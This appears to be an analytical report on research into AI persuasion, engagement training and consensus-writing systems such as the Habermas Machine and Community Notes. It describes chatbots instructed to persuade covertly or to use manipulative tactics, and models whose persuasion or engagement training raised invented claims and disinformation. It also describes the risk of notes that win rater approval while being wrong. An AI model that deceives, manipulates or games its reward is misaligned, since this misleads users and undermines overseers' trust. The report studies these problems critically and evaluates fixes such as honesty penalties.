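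*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI models had sizeable effects on behaviour, which may be harder to change than stated opinions. The study recruited 14,779 UK adults and had the models ask them to support one of eight causes. The actions included signing a real petition with their name and email address, and giving money to the organisation behind it. Politeness is a less convincing explanation for signing a real petition than for changing a survey answer, although these participants had also talked to the chatbot as part of a study they had signed up for.

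*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026) reports a field experiment that is the best evidence so far on AI persuasion in ordinary use. Some participants used an unmodified chatbot for eight weeks. Others used one instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever it could bring up the topic without arousing suspicion. The researchers chose this topic because they expected people to be fairly easy to persuade about it. At the end, some of the unmodified chatbot's users had a single conversation in which the AI argued openly, as in the earlier survey experiments.

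Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The open conversation was entirely about basic income, and people answered the survey right after it, whereas the covert chatbot had to wait for a chance to raise the subject. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gap is due to secrecy and how much to the amount of argument people received or the timing of the survey. It does show that a company can't assume the effect measured after an open conversation will carry over to a chatbot that slips politics into everyday conversations.

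Choosing replies with a reward model would not obviously change this. The largest increase in the *Science* paper, 51%, would raise the covert effect from 0.034 to only about 0.05 standard deviations. Still, if opinions follow a bell curve centred on the middle of the scale, a shift of 0.034 would move about 1.4% of people across the middle, which could matter in a close referendum if the change lasted until the vote. When the *Science* paper came out in December 2025, AISI saw little evidence that anyone was using such systems for malicious persuasion at scale.

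### Manipulation and differences between countries

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) describes tests by Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the UK, the United States and India. The paper defines manipulation as influence that gets around a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Giving someone relevant facts and sound reasons is ordinary persuasion by this definition.

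One study tested Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, investment and health. Two versions of the model had the same hidden goal. One was instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear. The other was given no instruction to manipulate and was told not to deceive. A control group read cards with arguments that favoured one side, which is a stricter comparison than a conversation about an unrelated topic such as cats.

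In the policy conversations, both versions changed opinions more often than the cards did, and made people more willing to sign a petition. Neither significantly increased donations. The version instructed to use manipulative tactics did so in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the other version, but was no more effective. This fits the finding that facts and evidence worked better than psychological strategies. The pattern was different for the other subjects. In health, only the manipulative version was better than the cards at reversing people's preferences.

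Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while results in the UK and the United States were often similar. Akbulut and colleagues warn that results from one region may not hold in another, a reasonable caution about experiments done only in the UK. But these tests combined the experimental conditions and compared how often an outcome occurred in each country. If people in India are more willing to sign petitions, the tests would find a difference even if the AI had the same effect everywhere.

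### The European ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans selling or using AI systems that rely on subliminal techniques, or on purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban applies only if the system aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. As Akbulut and colleagues point out, significant harm must also result or be likely. A related ban, with the same condition about harm, covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans apply to models of any size.

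A system like the one in the *Science* paper would probably not violate this ban in most political conversations. Facts and arguments generally leave people able to decide for themselves, and a 9-point move on a survey scale is neither a decision nor, in most cases, a significant harm. The deception would be harder for a developer to defend, because the models had instructions to hide their purpose and nearly a third of the claims in the most persuasive conversations were inaccurate. The developer could reply that it rewarded changes of opinion and never asked for falsehoods, but that defense would be much weaker if it had measured the loss of accuracy and released the system anyway.

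The ban would apply more clearly if somebody used the same method to sell a fraudulent investment or talk patients out of treatment, because the person targeted makes a definite decision and the harm is easy to identify. In politics, the harm may be spread over so many people that no single person suffers much. Akbulut and colleagues note that small harms to individuals may add up to large ones for society. Article 5 covers harm to groups, but a regulator would still have to show that the system was likely to cause it.

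Training a reward model on changes of opinion is not banned in itself, because Article 5 of the EU AI Act concerns systems that someone sells or uses. The Act separately classifies AI systems intended to influence elections or how people vote as high-risk, and allows them subject to duties such as risk management and human oversight. A persuasive chatbot that a campaign built to win votes would fall into this category even if it used only accurate facts.

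The ban on manipulation would be hard to apply to the chatbot in the field experiment. Arguing in secret for eight weeks looks much more like a deceptive technique than an open conversation does, but the chatbot hardly changed anyone's opinion, so significant harm would be difficult to prove. The open conversation had ten times the effect and would be far easier to defend as ordinary argument.

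## Simulated customers, voters and readers

Hackenburg and colleagues needed tens of thousands of paid conversations to train and test a reward for persuasion. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models without human judgements to sell products, win votes and attract likes. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, simulated the audience, and its choices determined which texts the models learned from. Training made the texts slightly more popular with this audience and, in most cases, slightly less honest.

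### Twenty film characters as the audience

El and Zou gave a model three tasks: writing short sales pitches from Amazon's descriptions of electronics, short campaign speeches from the biographies of candidates for Congress, and short social media posts from CNN and Daily Mail articles. They used 1,024 items per task for training and another 1,024 for testing. In every prompt, they instructed the model to stay faithful to the source.

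The audience consisted of 20 personas, each a short first-person biography of a film character. One was Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, and another was a washed-up actor who hates being typecast. For each persona, GPT-4o-mini read two texts, commented on them in character, and chose the product to buy, the candidate to support or the post to like. The personas saw only the finished texts, so they could not check claims against the source.

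El and Zou trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning (their name for rejection sampling), the model writes two texts per item and learns to imitate the one most personas preferred, along with the reasoning that preceded it. Text feedback adds training to predict each persona's comments, which can identify the part of a text that appealed, unlike a vote on the whole text.

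This is a mild form of training. If the audience ranked texts consistently, the better of two texts would beat a third, randomly drawn text two-thirds of the time. A model that imitated the winners perfectly would therefore win about 67% of contests against its untrained version. The table shows the actual win rates.

| Task | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
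| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales | 50.1% | 50.5% | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Elections | 52.4% | 53.0% | 54.2% | 54.9% |
| Social media | 55.4% | 57.5% | 52.8% | 52.4% |

The paper's abstract calls the 57.5% a "7.5% engagement boost", but this means 7.5 points above an even split, not 7.5% more likes. The 6.3% "increase in sales" is likewise a larger share of a fixed number of purchases, because the personas had to buy one of the two products.

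### What happened to accuracy

El and Zou then had GPT-4o check the texts for five kinds of harm. The table gives the share of texts it flagged.

| Harm | Qwen: untrained | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback | Llama: untrained | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
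| Populist language in speeches | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation in speeches | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Unsafe encouragement in posts | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

Harm rose in nine of the ten comparisons, which covered five harms in each of two models. The 188.6% rise in social media disinformation reported in the abstract is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts. On the same task, Llama's rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, and its posts still became more popular.

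The abstract also pairs figures from different training runs. It reports a 4.9% gain in vote share alongside 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. The gain comes from Llama with text feedback, while both increases come from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, whose vote share rose only 2.4 points. For sales, the 6.3% gain comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, and the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing comes from Llama with text feedback. Only the social media figures all come from one run, Qwen with text feedback.

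Several of the percentages rest on a handful of texts. Qwen's 57.1% rise in misrepresentation after rejection fine-tuning amounts to about 15 sales pitches out of 1,024 instead of 9, which could easily be chance. Its rise in social media disinformation, from 17 posts to 49, could not. Llama's fall, from about 80 posts to 57, is on the borderline. The standard deviations in the paper come from running the GPT-4o check three times, so they leave out the luck of which 1,024 items were in the test. Still, if harms were equally likely to rise or fall, nine or more rises out of ten would happen only about 1% of the time. (The ten comparisons overlap, so the true figure is somewhat higher.)

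The measured harms also depend on how each harm is defined. The disinformation check flags any text containing a number that is absent from the source. In El and Zou's example, an article reports that a bombing in the Pakistani city of Quetta killed at least 78 people, and the trained model's post gives 80. The check would miss an invented quotation that contained no number. Populist language counts as a harm even when every statement is true, because El and Zou argue that such rhetoric oversimplifies and divides.

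In one sales example, training introduces a false claim. The product is a protective cover for a Garmin watch, and its description does not mention silicone. The untrained model's pitch does not mention the material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch refers to "high-quality materials", and after training with text feedback, it refers to "soft and flexible silicone material". The concrete detail makes the cover sound better, and a customer who sees only the pitch has no reason to doubt it.

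False claims cannot explain much of the gain, though. Text feedback raised Llama's misrepresentation rate by 0.32 percentage points. Even if misrepresentation had turned every one of those extra pitches from an even chance into a certain win, it would account for only 0.16 points of the 5.9-point gain. For Qwen's social media posts, the same calculation gives at most 1.6 points out of 7.5. The models mostly became more popular in other ways and became somewhat less accurate in the process, much as Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model did with real participants.

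El and Zou repeated their experiments with a second simulated audience, described only by age, sex, education, income and whether each person lived in a city. The average gains were about as large or larger, but which harms appeared depended partly on the audience. Training raised 18 of the 20 harm rates with the film characters, compared with 13 of 20 with the demographic profiles. Misrepresentation and populism rose every time with both audiences, while unsafe encouragement fell on average with the demographic profiles.

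### The test on people

El and Zou also showed people 49 pairs of sales pitches, one from the untrained Llama and one from the version trained with text feedback, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. The 38 respondents who passed attention checks chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), very close to the 55.9% among the simulated customers.

The reported p-value of 0.00016 assumes the 925 answers are independent, but each pair of pitches got about 19 of them. If the true share preferring the trained pitch varied between pairs with a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin of error would be about 5 points either way instead of 3. People probably preferred the trained model's pitches, but the close match with the simulation may be partly luck.

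The test covered one model and one of the three tasks, so it provides no evidence about voters or social media users. It also cannot show whether people reward false claims, because at a misrepresentation rate of 2.6%, 49 pitches would include only one or two misleading ones. El and Zou suggest that training on real people might reduce the harms, because people can bring outside knowledge and punish made-up claims.

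### How well simulated audiences predict real ones

The most favourable evidence comes from survey experiments. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) collected 70 experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The researchers prompted GPT-4 to answer as many different Americans would, then compared the simulated answers across conditions. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human judges. An earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85. The correlation stayed high for studies that nobody had posted publicly before GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was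 not just remembering results. However, GPT-4 overestimated the size of effects, and correlations were lower in 15 larger studies with 606 effects.

Overestimated effect sizes do no harm to a method like El and Zou's, which uses only the order of two texts. A bigger problem is that two pitches for the same watch cover differ much less than the conditions of 70 unrelated experiments. If predictions and effects follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.85 means that the higher of two predictions matches the larger effect 82% of the time. If the predictions varied only a third as much, with errors of the same size, the correlation would drop to 0.47 and the success rate to 66%.

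Jung and An found that Claude Opus 5.5 picked the more clicked headline in 72.1% of pairs. They also tried a panel of eight personas played by Claude Sonnet 5.5. On a subset of 600 pairs, the panel was right 71.0% of the time, compared with 70.2% for Opus without personas and 87.0% for a small model trained on clicks. When Sonnet was shown the ten most similar pairs with their real results, it was right 71.2% of the time on the full set. *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (Maiorano, 2026) compared a panel of ten demographic personas with a single generic reader, and Jung and An report that the panel ranked headlines worse than the single reader did.

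A panel adds little when one model plays every member, because the members tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the errors of any two personas have a correlation of 0.5. The average of 20 personas is then only about as reliable as the average of two independent judges, and adding thousands more personas would not make it more reliable than that. *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment*, a summary of El and Zou's work, calls the small number of personas a significant limitation, but adding more of the same kind might not help much.

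Results for commercial tests are less encouraging than those for surveys. In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Hut and Masoero (2026), both at Amazon, simulated 67 past tests of marketing material on a large shopping site. Each test used 1,000 simulated shoppers, each based on the profile of a real customer who had taken part. The simulation got the direction of the effect right in 70% of tests. Always predicting an improvement would have been right in 57%, and repeating the real experiment would have given the same direction only about 69% of the time. The simulator also leaned towards predicting improvements, which helped its score on this set of tests. Hut and Masoero conclude that the 70% is not clear evidence that the simulation could tell good material from bad.

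Simulated customers may also be too willing to listen. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. Chen gave a language model each conversation up to some point, had it write the customer's next message, and compared that message with the real one. Among people who did not buy, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. After a sales pitch, simulated customers weighed up the offer 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real customers. An agent trained on these simulated customers would learn that pressure works better than it does on real customers.

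Chen argues that better prompting cannot fix this, but the evidence for that claim is weaker. The simulator had no information about who would eventually buy, so even one that was right on average would make non-buyers seem too keen and buyers not keen enough. When Chen prompted the simulator to allow for boredom or impatience, the average error fell to a fifth of its original size, and the remaining error roughly followed this pattern. The original simulator made both groups seem too keen, so the basic finding still holds. It is quite relevant to El and Zou's simulated customers, who could not choose to buy nothing.

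### How much human data a simulation saves

El and Zou's method needed no human judgements for training, but at this scale they would not have cost much. Twenty personas judging 1,024 pairs make 20,480 judgements. If people took half a minute over each and earned the $12 an hour that El and Zou paid their survey participants, the total would be about $2,050 per task for each model. OpenAI's 2019 experiment worked with only 5,000 human choices per style. Simulation saves much more for long conversations, or for training that needs new judgements after every update.

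Real data also improves predictions in a way that simulation can't easily match. Jung and An trained a simple text classifier on the results of 4,928 headline pairs, and it was right 74.7% of the time, slightly ahead of Opus 5.5. Each pair needed thousands of readers, which is easy for a publisher and nearly impossible for anyone else, so simulated audiences appeal most to people who have little means of checking them against real readers.

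A smaller amount of human data can correct a simulation instead of replacing it. Hut and Masoero had their simulated shoppers act out the period before each test, compared the results with what the same customers had really done, and fitted a correction. In 16 tests, this reduced the squared error of the predicted effects about 77-fold, which cut the typical error to about a ninth. The correction needed no new experiment because the company already had the data. But it mainly shrinks exaggerated effects, which may not help a training method that uses only the winner of each pair, because that method needs the simulation to pick the right winner.

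El and Zou make one argument for simulation that holds even if simulated customers don't behave like people. If shoppers start using AI assistants to buy things for them, the real customers will be language models, so training on simulated customers will be training on the actual audience.

### Adding honesty to the reward

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication, with stronger training and a better test of honesty. Researchers at Microsoft and Princeton had small Qwen models play the prosecutor in 1,221 historical trials from London's Old Bailey court. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so invented facts were easy to identify. A larger Qwen model played a juror and gave a probability of conviction after each of three speeches. The researchers trained the prosecutor models with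 GRPO for 100 steps, using the change in that probability as the reward.

With a juror who started at 10%, the 4-billion-parameter model raised the probability by 49 percentage points before training and 86 afterwards. Its inventions rose from about one per trial to more than six. Inventions also became more common when the researchers had the trained models sell houses and give nutrition advice. The juror was simulated, like El and Zou's customers, and the same large model both played the juror and looked for the inventions. But the rise is far too large to be due to chance in a few texts.

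Across 8,800 trials, honest methods such as logical appeals went with larger shifts in belief, as did misrepresentation and false information. The reward did not distinguish between them. Not all the invented claims were lies in the ordinary sense. When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether particular invented claims were true, versions from later in training accepted more of them.

Telling the two models which strategies were acceptable cut their use of bad ones by 6% and 14% before reinforcement learning began. Having them also imitate 614 honest examples cut it by 16% to 45%. Both effects faded once training rewarded only persuasion, although models that had imitated a stronger model's examples stayed somewhat more honest. Training the models to recognise inventions gave them almost perfect accuracy at that task but barely changed their behaviour in court. The most effective single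 change was to the reward:

reward = final belief − initial belief − 0.3 × number of dishonest or coercive strategies used

With this penalty, a bad strategy is worth using only if it raises the probability of conviction by more than 30 points. After 200 training steps, the two models used 57% and 55% fewer bad strategies, but the shift in belief grew by only 27% and 26%, compared with about 76% and 132% without the penalty. With the stronger model's examples added, the models used 72% and 60% fewer bad strategies, and the shift in belief grew by 31% and 49%.

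Coercion fell more than distortion did, perhaps partly because the formula counts each kind of strategy only once per trial. After one invented fact, further ones in the same trial add no penalty. Penalizing every false claim would fix this, though Wei and colleagues did not test it. El and Zou already had GPT-4o checks that could supply a similar penalty. They suggest using such checks in training but warn that no set of checks will catch everything.

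A penalty of this kind requires knowing the facts of each case. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, propose using customer complaints instead. They simulated a marketplace in which language models write product listings. Under competitive pressure, the models invented product features at rates of 63% to 80% despite an instruction to be honest. The proposed rule allows for the few complaints that even honest sellers receive, and lowers a seller's rating, and therefore their sales, for complaints beyond that number. The models invented features much less when a falling rating also triggered a reminder to reconsider what might have caused it.

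Yang and colleagues prompted their models instead of training them, and the complaints were also simulated. But marketplaces already record sales and complaints, and a drop in sales after complaints could serve as a delayed reward. This reward would work for the watch cover, because the buyer eventually receives it and can see what it is made of. But someone who reads that 80 people died in Quetta will probably never learn that the article said 78, and so would have no reason to complain.

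## Statements rated acceptable by people who disagree

El and Zou rewarded a text for winning over most of an audience. Google DeepMind used the same kind of training to write statements that people on both sides of a political question could accept. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues developed the first version with 3,211 UK participants, at a cost of about £46,000 (*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, 2022).

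### Predicting what each person would accept

Participants worked in groups of four or five. Each participant read a question, such as whether to lower speed limits, and wrote a short opinion. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, generated candidate statements for the group from these opinions. Participants then rated their agreement with each statement, and its quality, from 1 to 7.

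Bakker and colleagues fine-tuned Chinchilla to imitate statements with an average quality rating of at least 6. They ignored agreement ratings at this stage so that the model would keep producing a variety of positions. They then used the agreement ratings to train a reward model, which took a question, one person's opinion and a statement as input and predicted how likely that person was to agree with the statement. Each participant rated six statements, which gave 15 preference pairs before ties were removed.

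This reward model, unlike an ordinary one, scores a text separately for each member of the group, so it can predict that a statement about taxing the rich will please one person and annoy another. To write a statement for a new group, the system generates 16 candidates and picks the one with the highest combined score across the members (best-of-n sampling).

To combine the scores, the researchers used a family of formulas from welfare economics. If u is a person's score, the value of a statement to the group is

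W = (average of u^(1 − α))^(1 / (1 − α))

Here α (alpha) sets how much weight the formula gives to the least satisfied members. At α = 0 the formula gives the ordinary average, and at α = 1 it gives the geometric mean. As α grows without limit, only the lowest score counts. Suppose five people would score statement A at 7, 7, 7, 7 and 2, and statement B at 5 each.

| Rule | Statement A | Statement B | Choice |
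| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α = 0 (average) | 6.00 | 5.00 | A |
| α = 1 (geometric mean) | 5.45 | 5.00 | A |
| α = 2 | 4.67 | 5.00 | B |
| Lowest score only | 2.00 | 5.00 | B |

With real groups, changing the rule for choosing a statement made no reliable difference to the average rating or to the rating from the least satisfied member. Bakker and colleagues suggest that statements chosen by the average already took account of minority views. The 16 candidates may also have been so similar that the rules usually picked the same one.

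Groups preferred the system's statements to those of a prompted Chinchilla more than 70% of the time. When a question had initially split the group, everyone agreed with at least one of the system's statements in 40.8% of cases. Most of the improvement over prompting came from fine-tuning the model to imitate good statements. In a regression, this fine-tuning added 0.40 to agreement, and choosing among 16 candidates by predicting each person's agreement added another 0.12, about a quarter of the total.

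### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, turned this system into a mediator. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Their study had 5,734 participants in the UK.

As before, each member of a group privately writes an opinion, and the machine generates 16 candidate statements. A reward model with 1.4 billion parameters predicts how each member would rank them, and a simulated election uses those predictions to pick a winner. The machine repeats this to produce several winners. The members rank these, and a second election uses their rankings to choose one. Each member then privately writes a critique of the chosen statement, and the machine uses the critiques, the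 original opinions and the chosen statement to write revised statements. The members rank these to select one, then choose between it and the earlier statement.

Both elections use the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time. If a majority prefers one statement to each of the others, that statement wins, and the method has a rule for cases where there is no such statement. Near-copies of a statement do not split its vote. But the method uses only the order of people's preferences, not their strength. Statement A in the table would beat B by four votes to one, however much the fifth person disliked A.

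To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 439 people in 75 groups and made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators had training and could earn a bonus for each statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine wrote longer statements (126 words on average against 105), but people still endorsed them more after the researchers adjusted for length. The mediators were not professionals, and this test left out the critique round, so it doesn't show how the full procedure compares with a skilled mediator.

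The critiques improved the statements. In the three main sets of groups, participants chose the revised statement over the first one 64% to 68% of the time. People might prefer whichever statement comes last, so the researchers gave 245 other participants revised statements written with and without their critiques, and these participants ranked the ones written with critiques higher.

### Less division within groups

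Tessler and colleagues measured division by asking group members before and after discussion whether they agreed with a position such as "Taxes are too high". Group agreement is the difference between the percentages on each side, so a 3–2 split scores 20 and a 4–1 split scores 60. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average across 1,047 discussions. One person joining the majority in a group of five adds 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one person switching in every five groups, or one person in 25. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

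Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without any group statements, and their agreement did not change, so seeing other views was not enough to bring people together. The opinions of people who saw the group statements did change, even though the training had rewarded only endorsement of the statement.

The researchers also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change. Tessler and colleagues argue that bias in the machine did not cause these shifts, because groups that received more statements leaning towards a position were not significantly more likely to move that way. But the estimated effect was positive (p = 0.15), and every group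 in the assembly used the machine, so bias could still have had a small effect.

### How Community Notes counts agreement

The Habermas Machine asks five people to approve a statement about their own opinions. Community Notes, a feature of X (formerly Twitter), applies a similar idea to a whole platform. Volunteers write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate them as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if its helpfulness score is high enough. The score comes from fitting this formula to all the ratings:

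predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + rater's viewpoint × note's slant

The algorithm infers each rater's viewpoint from their past ratings. Raters are not asked about their politics, but in practice the inferred viewpoints closely follow the left–right divide. The slant term accounts for support that comes mainly from one side, so only support that viewpoint cannot explain counts toward the helpfulness score.

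Suppose 900 raters with viewpoint −1 and 100 with viewpoint +1 rate two notes. The first is rated helpful by 95% of the larger camp and 15% of the smaller one, or 87% overall. The second is rated helpful by 70% of each camp. Ignoring rater leniency and the refinements of the real algorithm, the first note has a slant of −0.4 and a level of 0.55 (halfway between 0.95 and 0.15). The second has no slant and a level of 0.70, so it scores higher despite getting fewer helpful votes. In this simple case, the rule gives each camp equal weight regardless of its size. A note can still score well if one camp likes it more than the other does. For example, a note rated helpful by all of one camp and half of the other would score 0.75.

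Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, proposed using this helpfulness score to train language models, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. The nine researchers included Bakker and three people who worked at X. A reward model would predict how different types of rater would respond to a draft, and the score calculated from those predictions would be the reward. Only humans would rate the finished notes.

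### What X deployed

X admitted the first AI note writers in September 2025. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the company's own system, the Community Writer. It drafts notes with two versions of X's language model Grok, one of which was trained further on Community Notes data about what people found helpful. This resembles the 2025 proposal, but Miller and colleagues describe the training only briefly and do not mention a reward calculated from the predicted ratings of different camps.

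Much of the system selects which notes to keep. Each version of Grok writes up to three drafts, and a model trained on past ratings picks the best. Another customised Grok predicts whether raters will find the note helpful and can block it. After submission, another model monitors the ratings and can delete a failing note after as few as three ratings. Over four weeks in June 2026, the largest feed supplied 682,889 posts. The system drafted notes for 76,787 of them and submitted notes on 8,981. Human raters made notes on 946 of those posts public.

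During those weeks, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those rated helpful, while using 22% of the ratings. It produced nearly four times as many helpful notes per rating as all other writers combined, partly because it withdraws weak notes early. The daily number of helpful notes on X, from humans and AI together, rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. These figures measure the whole system, so they don't isolate how much training on ratings contributed.

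Prompted models with no such training can also write notes that people like. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, compared 1,614 notes from an AI writer of this kind with 1,332 human notes, using 108,169 ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the AI notes scored about 0.10 higher with neutral and left-leaning raters, but only 0.01 higher with right-leaning ones. The AI notes reached helpful status less often (13.1% against 18.0%). The writer could act only after enough users had flagged a post, so its notes appeared later and collected fewer ratings, which lowers the score. Among raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes had the higher average score.

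### Bland or mistaken text

Li and colleagues warn that a model trained only to raise this score would settle on a safe, "optimally inoffensive" style. They suggest also rewarding new styles and approaches, but did not test this. A 2022 study by Bakker and colleagues gives some reassurance about group statements. When the researchers left out one or two members' opinions without telling them, those members agreed with the statement less, by 0.47 points out of 7, but rated its quality about the same. The statements therefore reflected the particular group's opinions and were not just pleasant generalities.

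A system can also avoid offence by writing nothing. The Community Writer uses a model to skip posts that seem unlikely to get a helpful note, which saves raters' time but also directs effort away from topics on which they seldom agree. Posts often go without a visible note when people write the notes, too. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites a finding that 91% of posts with a proposed note never display one. According to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), the company NewsGuard found no note on 93.1% of the false claims it checked about the US midterm elections. More AI drafts would help with posts for which nobody had written a note, but not with those on which raters were divided.

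Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the Habermas Machine does not check facts and may turn ill-informed opinions into an ill-informed statement. They say other democratic processes share this weakness, and recommend using the machine within a larger process with carefully chosen participants. Citizens' assemblies usually hear from experts, but their online version did not. Community Notes has better evidence of accuracy on one subject, COVID-19 vaccines, where medical professionals judged 98% of notes accurate. That study predates AI-written notes, and the evidence on vaccines is much clearer than the evidence on many political claims.

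### Minority views

A statement can include a minority's reasons without adopting its conclusion, as in one randomly chosen example from the 2022 study. Of three people asked about lowering speed limits, one was in favor, citing pollution, fuel and road deaths. The other two were mostly content with the current limits. The group statement called those limits appropriate and recommended educating drivers about fuel and pollution.

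Tessler and colleagues measured how much weight minority opinions had in the group statements. They used numerical representations of the texts to place the opinions and statements on a line between agreement and disagreement. People in the minority made up 29% of a group on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statement, matching their share of the group, and 0.36 after the critiques, above that share.

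Opinions still moved more often towards the majority. In groups that began divided, the majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%. The paper's summary also reports greater "perceived fairness" for the machine than for human mediators. But when 155 outside judges compared the statements, they found no significant difference in how fairly each summarised the opinions or whether it included the minority view. Bakker and colleagues also warn that someone could present such a statement as unanimous and use it to justify a decision the minority opposed.

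X has tried something similar to the critique round. Since February 2026, Grok has drafted "collaborative notes" and revised them in response to volunteers' suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied 19,146 versions of these notes. Revision raised their scores, but the system adopted only 1.2% of suggestions based on personal values, compared with 37.7% of those criticising a source. This makes sense for a factual note, but it gives people with moral objections little influence on the wording. Few people rated the collaborative notes, which is largely why only 1.8% reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human ones.

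Private mediation also leaves out much of what people gain from meeting. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistical findings but argues that AI should support the human relationships involved in democratic participation. Tessler and colleagues concede that participants in their procedure can't see each other's body language and have little chance to get to know the other members of their group.

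### Writers that learn to please raters

The most serious risk Li and colleagues describe is "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write notes that seem neutral and well sourced but are wrong. Better models could make this worse by assembling convincing evidence for almost any claim. To counter this, the researchers propose giving raters AI assistance, such as one model that attacks a note and another that defends it.

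X's rules add to the pressure to please raters. A writer's daily quota depends on its hit rate, which is its notes rated helpful minus those rated unhelpful, divided by all its notes that count. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. This quota discourages spam, but it also rewards any style that raters like. Miller and colleagues measure their system's success by ratings, views and speed, none of which would show that a persuasive note was wrong.

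In Li and Bakker's test, raters who found fault with a note marked AI and human notes as incorrect about equally often (24.0% and 22.6%), and the AI cited sources with better reputations for accuracy. These results don't suggest that the AI was winning approval with false claims. Its typical mistake was writing unnecessary notes. The same raters marked 36.6% of its notes as unnecessary, against 25.7% for humans, often because the AI had corrected a joke or an opinion. But the AI had not learned from ratings, so the test provides little evidence about a model that has.

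### The signal, the voting rule and the final choice

An agreement rating given right after reading is similar to a thumbs-up, so a model trained on one person's ratings could learn to flatter that person, as ChatGPT did. Agreement ratings do avoid one problem with Meta's chatbots, because they don't reward a model for keeping people talking or bringing them back every day.

Combining ratings from people who disagree gives stronger protection against flattery and partisan anger, because text that pleases one camp usually loses support in the other. It gives little protection against false claims that both camps like or that neither can check. The experimental evidence for the voting rule is also limited, since different rules gave similar results in 2022 and no Community Notes study compared a writer trained on agreement across camps with one trained on total votes.

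Human selection catches the reward model's mistakes, because people judge the finished text before it becomes the group's statement or a public note. How well this works depends heavily on who chooses. Advertisers also approved AdLlama's texts, but they profited from the clicks, whereas members of a divided group have reason to reject a statement that misrepresents them. Community Notes raters can reject a bad note, but they can choose only from the notes that have been written. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, reported in May 2026 that eight AI bots were writing half of the notes, on topics and in languages that reflected the bots' set-up. DiResta (2026) writes in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X itself runs the six that dominate. X replies that people value these notes and still decide which ones appear. Humans also continue to fill gaps, since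 30% of posts with a helpful note have no AI proposal.

Human raters cannot filter out an error that they share with the model trained on their ratings. Specialists could check a random sample of published AI notes for such errors, as medical professionals did for the vaccine notes. X could then penalise inaccurate notes when it trains the model.
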